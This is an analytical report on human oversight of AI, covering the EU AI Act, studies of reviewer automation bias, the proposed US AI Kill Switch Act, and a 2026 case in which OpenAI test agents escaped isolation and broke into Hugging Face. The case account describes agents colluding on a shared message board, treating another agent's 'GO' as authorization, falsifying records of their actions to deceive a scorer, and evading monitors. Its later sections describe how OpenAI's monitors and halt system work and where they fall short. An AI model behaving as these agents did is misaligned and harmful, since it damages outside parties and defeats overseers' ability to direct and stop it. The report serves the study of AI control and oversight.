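Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate, although these are some of the areas where a false match does the most harm.

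A second reviewer helps only if they check the match independently. Suppose each reviewer catches 40% of false matches. One reviewer lets 60% through, and two independent reviewers let 36% through (0.6 × 0.6). If the second reviewer sees a colleague's approval and goes along with it, the figure stays close to 60%.

### Faults and attacks

People can do little to oversee a system that breaks easily or that an attacker has altered. The European Commission's *Article 15* therefore requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is.

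Robustness means resilience to errors and faults, which a provider might achieve with backup systems. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become later training data. For example, if loan software learns only from accepted applicants, its data won't show that some of the people it rejected would have repaid, so its mistaken rejections reinforce themselves.

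Cybersecurity concerns outsiders who try to change what the system does. Article 15 lists AI-specific attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. This is close to the distinction Zhao draws for Chinese engineers between safety and security, and the Act has the advantage of using separate words. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find legal shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty is clear from the text, which does not define an "appropriate" level and leaves the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks.

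### What the deployer must do

A provider can supply a stop button, but only the deployer can assign someone to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because an overseer who needs her manager's permission to halt a system has to wait for the manager to respond.

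Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay". Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and people subject to decisions under Annex III have a right to know that AI was involved. A bank or other financial institution meets the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial law.

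Splitting the work this way leaves a gap on automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine what they call an asymmetric division of responsibility between providers and deployers. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but much of the bias depends on the deployer's decisions, such as how many cases overseers have to clear in an hour and whether anyone criticizes them for disagreeing with the system.

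### Loss of control in the code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and agents. These apply to the developer regardless of how its customers use the model. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

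The code names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always consider, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and evasion of oversight. This definition is narrower than the first part of Li's, under which any missed goal would count. The code's definition can also apply before a catastrophe has begun.

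A signatory has to work out how the risk could arise, test the model for the relevant abilities and tendencies, and compare the results with risk levels it defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw it. The weakness is that each company sets its own levels, so two signatories could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions.

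The code also covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis by DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, describes four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power to run tests on a model, they would struggle to investigate its attempts to evade oversight.

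After a serious incident, signatories have 2 to 15 days to send the authorities a first report, depending on the harm. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to an outside server. There is no comparable deadline for shutting the model down. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about actual incidents.

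### What is in force in December 2026

The rules on general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The oversight rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

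| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including some kinds of manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without consent, or of children |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 15 and 26 for the sensitive areas in Annex III |
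| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for regulated products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The EU did not change the wording of Articles 14, 15 and 26, but some changes elsewhere affect them. A system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on connected products, now counts as meeting those of Article 15. Industrial machinery moves to its own law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements for AI by August 2028. The general duty to train staff about AI is weaker, because companies must support their employees' AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

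The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system that is on the market before its start date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without the oversight functions that a competitor launching a month later would need. Most software changes often, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on which updates regulators treat as significant.

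### How far the standards have come

One reason the EU gave for the delay was that technical standards were missing. Article 14 is short and general, and European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the detail. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The two bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), then adopted an exceptional procedure that lets them skip the final formal vote on a draft if its public consultation goes well. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was still not satisfied with how openly they work. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development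 of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, she asked the Commission to make sure that they improve.

So far only one standard has reached the Official Journal. It covers quality management, and the Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standards on cybersecurity and human oversight are still drafts. The German standards institute, DIN, published the human oversight draft for comment in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the German consultation ended on 7 October.

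The draft standard on oversight addresses several matters that Article 14 leaves open. Its table of contents lists clauses on the "reaction timeframe", cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, testing for automation bias, and keeping the two reviewers of a biometric match independent of each other. If the final standard requires providers to meet a reaction timeframe, it will bring something like the timing condition into European practice.

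Until then, companies can turn to national guides, such as the Article 14 guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Testing will remain difficult even with a standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, with experiments on real overseers, which are expensive and depend on the setting. An inspector with a checklist can confirm in a minute that the loan officer has an override button, but to learn whether she presses it at the right moments, he would have to give her cases with known errors.

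### Do overseers catch the errors?

Researchers have run experiments of this kind, with mostly discouraging results. The largest recent one comes from the EU's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, others from a system designed to be fair, and others worked without AI.

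The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. Those who worked without AI showed less gender bias, though other biases remained. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The professionals may not have been careless, because discrimination is hard to see one case at a time. A recruiter who reads that a woman scored 61 cannot know that a man with the same record would have scored 68. Someone who compared the average scores of 500 men and 500 women might notice the gap at once. For this type of error, a person who studies the system's overall results is probably a better overseer than one who approves each decision.

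Medical studies test errors that a skilled person can see in a single case. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

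Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with a language model's advice available. One group got sound advice throughout and scored 85% on average. The other group got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73%. The trial was small and involved no real patients. Still, it is a warning against relying on item (b), since these doctors had more preparation than many overseers will get.

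Some research finds no special deference to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because people who defer to any confident adviser will also defer to a mistaken machine. The result also suggests that a second human reviewer may defer to the first.

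### A reviewer who removes one error

An overseer's record includes both the errors she corrects and the correct decisions she overturns. Suppose an employer's software sorts 1,000 job applications and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000, corrects 20 of the 50 errors, and overturns 19 of the 950 correct decisions.

errors left = 50 − 20 + 19 = 49

She has changed 39 decisions and left one fewer error overall. If each application takes her two minutes, she spent more than 33 hours removing that one error. She isn't bad at the job, since she overturns 40% of the wrong decisions and only 2% of the right ones. That makes her 20 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. But right decisions are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so the ratio has to be above 19 for her to reduce errors at all.

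The same reviewer's value changes with the quality of the machine.

| Machine's errors in 1,000 | She corrects | She adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

The same reviewer, with the same skill, removes a third of the errors when the system is poor but more than doubles them when it is very good. A law that requires the same kind of review for every system could therefore make the most accurate systems worse.

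She would do better reviewing fewer cases. If the software can mark the 200 applications with the lowest confidence scores, and 40 of the 50 errors are among them, she corrects 16 errors and adds about 3. That leaves about 37 errors for a fifth of the work. This depends on the errors being concentrated in the cases the software marks. A system that gives high confidence scores to wrong decisions about a whole group of applicants would not send her those cases.

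The count also leaves out some benefits of review. It weights all errors equally, though a reviewer may be better at spotting the worst ones. If she notices that 15 of her 20 corrections concern applicants with foreign diplomas, the employer can stop using the software until the provider repairs it, which could prevent hundreds of later errors. Items (a) and (e) of Article 14 cover this kind of oversight, which the experiments on individual decisions did not test.

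### Agents that act before anyone can look

So far the machine has recommended something and a person has decided, but an AI agent may act without that human decision. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that an agent can complete several steps and change an outside system before anyone reviews the result. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight seems ill-suited to systems designed to operate largely without people.

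They describe an agent from Anthropic that ran a vending machine in the offices of the Wall Street Journal. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A stop button would have been little help once the console was gone. The objection is that an agent can act too quickly for an overseer to stop it, and that some of its actions can't be undone. A faster overseer would address only the first problem.

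One response is to require human approval before risky actions. The Act already does this for biometric matches, which two people must confirm before anyone acts on them. Similarly, an agent could buy and sell snacks freely but need a person's approval to give away anything worth more than $20. This removes the problem of speed but not automation bias. As with the clerk who approved the office agent's payments, it works well only when there are few requests.

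Limits on an agent's permissions work even when the overseer isn't watching. If the vending agent can spend only $50 a day and its manager checks the accounts every evening, it can lose at most $50 of cash between checks, however fast it acts. A provider can build such a limit into the system, which is the preferred approach under Article 14 where feasible. But a limit prevents only harms that somebody anticipated. A spending cap would not have prevented the loss of the console, which was already in stock, and an agent that can send email can do damage without spending anything.

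The remaining option is to let the agent act and review a sample of its actions afterwards. The draft European standard has a category for this "retrospective review", alongside continuous monitoring and alerts that call a person in. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only one action is wrong, the chance of finding it is 3%. Sampling is therefore good for finding common faults that the company can repair, but nearly useless against a single disastrous act.

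The choice among the three should depend on what the action could do: approval for acts that nobody can undo, limits on how much the agent can do between checks, and samples for the rest. It is less clear whether European regulators will accept this for high-risk systems. The measures need only be proportionate, which favours this arrangement, but under item (d) an overseer should be able to override the system "in any particular situation". If an agent rejects 10,000 job applicants and a recruiter reviews a sample of 300, she has the power to reverse any of the other 9,700 rejections but will never look at them.

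## The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the isolated computers they were confined to and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. No person directed the steps. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public before OpenAI learned of its agents' part, about a week after the break-in ended. OpenAI had the power to switch its agents off, so the case mainly tests other parts of control, namely whether anyone was watching and whether they acted on what they saw.

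### How the agents came to attack another company

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began sharing messages during training on 12 May. An agent that needed a missing file left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for it. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but others found the note, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet from tasks that did not allow internet access.

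The July attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI uses the test to measure how much damage a model could do, so it switches off some of the safeguards that protect its public products. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up on these 198 tasks, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among them.

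Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to the news site The Decoder. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

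The agents searched Hugging Face for clues to how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their messages show that they expected it to reject a code obtained by cheating. Early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR found that the agents could already produce the right codes within hours of finding each other. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise their scores.

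Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them held back until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated the message as authorization. Others refused to take part. An agent that accepts permission from any other agent is not reliably under its developer's direction, even if it would also obey the developer.

### Who noticed, and when

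OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. The dates below come mainly from its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected service offline |
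| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
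| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a last version of the research model that it had missed |

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, credits Hugging Face with detecting and containing the intrusion. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected its data.

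OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which are AI systems that read the reasoning a model writes as it works, might have caught the attack sooner. They already covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI had not turned them on for these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

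Much of this record relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the company's response and planned repairs, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the enormous transcripts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents behind the intrusion. Without those instructions, outsiders cannot tell how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits.

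### The timing condition and the published dates

Suppose the timing condition is measured from 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet. OpenAI then had three days to act before they took the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The alert that led it to act came on 19 July.

11 days to detect + about 1 day to decide and begin stopping > 3 days to harm

Even with an instant decision and an instant switch, OpenAI would have been eight days late, or six days late counting from the end of the break-in on 13 July.

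The earlier warnings were different because people did detect something. The team's observation in late May came about 46 days before the break-in, the alert of 27 June 14 days before, and the alert of 5 July 6 days before. Each would have left enough time for a slow decision. On 27 June the staff traced the activity to the right test and knew that agents were using the service as a message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not understand what the messages meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

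Stopping also took longer than the calculation suggests. OpenAI began halting the tests on 19 July but did not report the research model's whole family shut down until 23 July, and on 29 July it found another version still running. If that version had been attacking someone, stopping it would have taken ten days.

### What the UN panel concluded

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the incident on 21 September. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the main finding in the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had long warned that control could fail if an AI system had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In this incident, he says, all three were present at once outside a laboratory.

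The record contains evidence of each condition. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents pursued a passing score by any means, including deceiving the scorer. They were capable enough to find previously unknown software flaws, and they shared their discoveries with one another. The environment allowed the intrusion because the tests ran with reduced safeguards and without the chain-of-thought monitors, on infrastructure that the agents could use to communicate.

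If all three conditions have to be present, weakening any one of them should help. OpenAI later found in tests that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Even that reduction may not be enough, because a hundredth of 700 attacking agents is still 7, and in July hundreds of agents were using a single agent's discovery within hours.

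The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the page that presents the brief. The panel cautions that people's success in stopping these agents does not show that they could stop more capable ones. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adopt, but makes no recommendations.

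Whether the July intrusion was a loss of control depends on the definition. It arguably meets the panel's definition, because for days OpenAI could not reliably direct or constrain its agents, even though the tests stopped soon after OpenAI intervened. It does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control.

### Rogue agents or bad management?

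Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel has described a corporate failure as a technical mystery. They say the system "did exactly what it was built to do", because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces any rules. They also object to the panel's language, which they think moves the blame from the company to the model. The panel's brief has a disclaimer that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it goes on to describe agents that "willingly" took risks for their group.

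Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, count 64 days from OpenAI's first observation on 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July, and they trace the failures in between to decisions by people. They see no evidence that the agents "could not be controlled". They worry that an investigator who begins by asking why the model misbehaved may help the company argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The worry is practical because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries.

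The critics have the better case on who should answer for the intrusion, and the panel's findings support them. The panel says the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" is that basic security practices were overlooked. People at OpenAI ran the tests without the monitors, let one test continue on 27 June and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI never ordered the break-in, but it had overall control of its agents under the test that Li Qiang borrows from international law.

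The critics go too far, though, when they treat the agents' behaviour as irrelevant. Some agents that found the message board declined to join in, so the environment alone did not determine what agents did, and training might make refusal more common. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The claim that the agents could be controlled is true in the sense that they could be switched off, but from 8 to 19 July the people who could have done so did not know that the agents were out again.

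The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to turn on its monitors, but engineers still need technical research to learn how to train an agent to stop when a task is impossible. In a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, the panel adds that courts would face hard questions about causation and reasonable care, and that some losses may be too large for one firm to cover. Reasonable care looks easier to judge in this case, since OpenAI had the alerts and already used the monitors elsewhere.

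### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its training in August. It also began to require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

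Within weeks, a research model again gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). During the pause, it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. Persistence had also contributed to the July attack. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

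The most specific change is a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt them. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how the system works in *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026). Each time a job requests more output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission, and it refuses if somebody has ordered a stop. The delay arises because the software stores permissions briefly instead of looking them up each time. If the control system fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system works again. In November the system covered OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to others.

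OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Operators in other dangerous industries must make them, and OpenAI now thinks developers should need structured safety documents before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Each more capable model may behave in ways its predecessor did not. In November the company added outside scrutiny, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will examine the company's models and monitoring from within.

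### What the changes leave unsolved

The new arrangements would have met the timing condition in July, provided that the monitors raised the alarm in time and someone classed it as severe. If the alarm had come a day before the breach, staff would, on paper, have needed at most 30 minutes to decide and 35 seconds to stop the agents. The staff who handled the alert of 27 June traced it to real activity but did not think it was serious enough to stop the test.

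The 35 seconds a halt takes matter less than the time needed to detect the agents and decide to stop them. Hugging Face's count of the agents' actions averages one every 12 seconds, so they would have taken about 3 more during the halt, and nearly 150 if deciding to halt them had taken 30 minutes. They finished the attack undetected. The record of running jobs may be more valuable than the fast switch, because it could have shown OpenAI in July that it had missed a version of the model.

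METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified parts. The agents did this to deceive the scorer, but a monitor that reads the same records could also be deceived. The panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

Stopping a model also does not undo what it has done. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to an internal service. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed those keys. Anyone who stops a model therefore also has to search for stolen passwords, altered files and programs still running on other people's computers.

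The halt system works only on OpenAI's infrastructure and under rules that OpenAI wrote. The company expects models from other developers, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon, and expects people to then direct such attacks on purpose. The US AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that followed the incident, would put shutdown capability into law.

### Full control and bounded control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI, so he would not expect any list of safeguards to be complete. He begins by distinguishing four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned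 control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has concluded that exercise would do them good.

The passenger gets a more sensible car at each step but has less say over where it goes. Yampolskiy concludes that no version offers both complete safety and complete human control. He also describes a paradox in the literal version. A machine that must follow every order cannot follow the order "Disobey!", because both obeying and disobeying it break the rule.

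His more important argument is that people can't guarantee control of a system unless they can predict what it will do, understand why, and verify that it contains no dangerous errors. He collects results from several fields that suggest limits on all three, especially when the system is more capable than the people checking it. For example, someone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion. The July incident fits this argument in one respect, since OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and thought it sound, but the agents found flaws nobody knew about. According to the UN panel's July report, as summarised in Global Issues' *'The science is here'* (2026), evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating.

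The best reply is that regulators need only bounded control, meaning that a particular system in a particular setting cannot take certain actions, and that someone can stop it within a stated time. The paradox does not apply to claims of this kind. A lift cannot obey an order to go up and stay where it is, but inspectors can still certify that its brakes work. Similarly, people can make sure that a chess program has no access to a bank account without predicting its moves. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report on managing agents, whose principles are bounded in this way. They include least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), interruptibility and human oversight. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) warns that misaligned goals may do more harm where people cede all control, which is a reason to keep some control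 even if full control is impossible.

Bounded control still has to work against the system it is meant to confine. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, July and September, disproving the bounded claim that they could not. Yampolskiy's argument gets stronger as models get better at finding flaws, since a barrier that held against last year's model may not hold against this year's. A regulator who relies on bounds would have to repeat the tests for each more capable model and withhold access until that model passes. If no environment can hold a model, the remaining bound is not to train it. OpenAI applied that bound temporarily when it stopped training in September.

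## The US AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion. In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

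### Which companies and models the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it meets both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' earnings. A company that earns $2 billion from a model trained with $50 million of computing is therefore outside the bill. Press accounts agree on the two thresholds but not on how they combine. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports that the rules would cover firms above the revenue threshold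 and "also cover" models above the computing threshold, which suggests that either is enough.

The computing threshold is set in dollars, so the amount of computing needed to reach it changes with market prices. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. If the rent falls to $1, the cost of training a model with 60 million chip-hours drops from $120 million to $60 million, and the model leaves the category even though it is as capable as before.

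The revenue test is harder to apply. The $500 million must come from "such technology", which could mean all of a company's covered models together or each one separately. If each model is counted separately, a new one would have no revenue from the previous year, so the law would not cover it when its developer knows least about how it behaves in use. Counting the models together makes more sense, but the text allows either reading.

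DHS could fix both problems when it updates the two definitions. Working through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it would have to do so by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

### What a developer must be able to do

The bill lists four abilities that every covered company must maintain:

- stop the model from producing output
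- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS has identified as a risk
- shut the model down.

The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), adds throttling, which means slowing a model or giving it less computing power. The bill requires DHS only to consider mandating throttling, as part of a graduated scheme that also includes disabling one capability, suspending the model, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

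The Act sets no time limit for any of the four abilities. A company whose switch takes six hours would seem to comply unless DHS wrote a limit into its rules. OpenAI's halt system, which works within 35 seconds, shows that a much shorter limit is practical for at least some models.

A compliance clause weakens the duty further. Under the bill, a fault caused by a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a drill, but the clause also applies when a switch fails during an emergency, so the company could avoid a fine by repairing the switch three weeks later.

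### What counts as loss of control

DHS could order action only after one of four kinds of "covered incident". In the first, a model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a model that changes its safety restrictions without authorization or gains access to its own weights.

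This definition is closer to the first part of Li Qiang's than to the strict one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because it requires neither harm nor a lasting inability to stop the system. If a coding agent deletes a program's tests because it can't make the program pass them, it has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, and the company would have 15 days to report the incident to DHS. A developer with millions of users might find thousands of such cases a week.

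An advantage of a broad definition is that DHS would not have to wait for 10 deaths before acting. The definition would work better if it also required, for example, that the model got around a security control or affected a system outside its task. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity agency would decide which incidents count, but the bill directs the agency to update only the definitions of covered companies and covered technology.

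### Orders, appeals and fines

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto an order. The action ordered must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The opinion article *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes the rule as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The Act's text is looser, because a Secretary who thought a shutdown proportionate could order one without first trying a milder measure.

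After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance and report to Congress.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security, who issues the shutdown order, to reconsider it. The order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, so a company that takes the full 48 hours can wait up to a week after the order for a decision. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is denied. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

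Fines reach $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day, the larger fine is more than 14 times its daily revenue. For one that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the fine is about 15% of daily revenue, and the company might prefer to pay it. DHS could then ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably be a stronger threat than the fine.

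### The two incidents behind the bill

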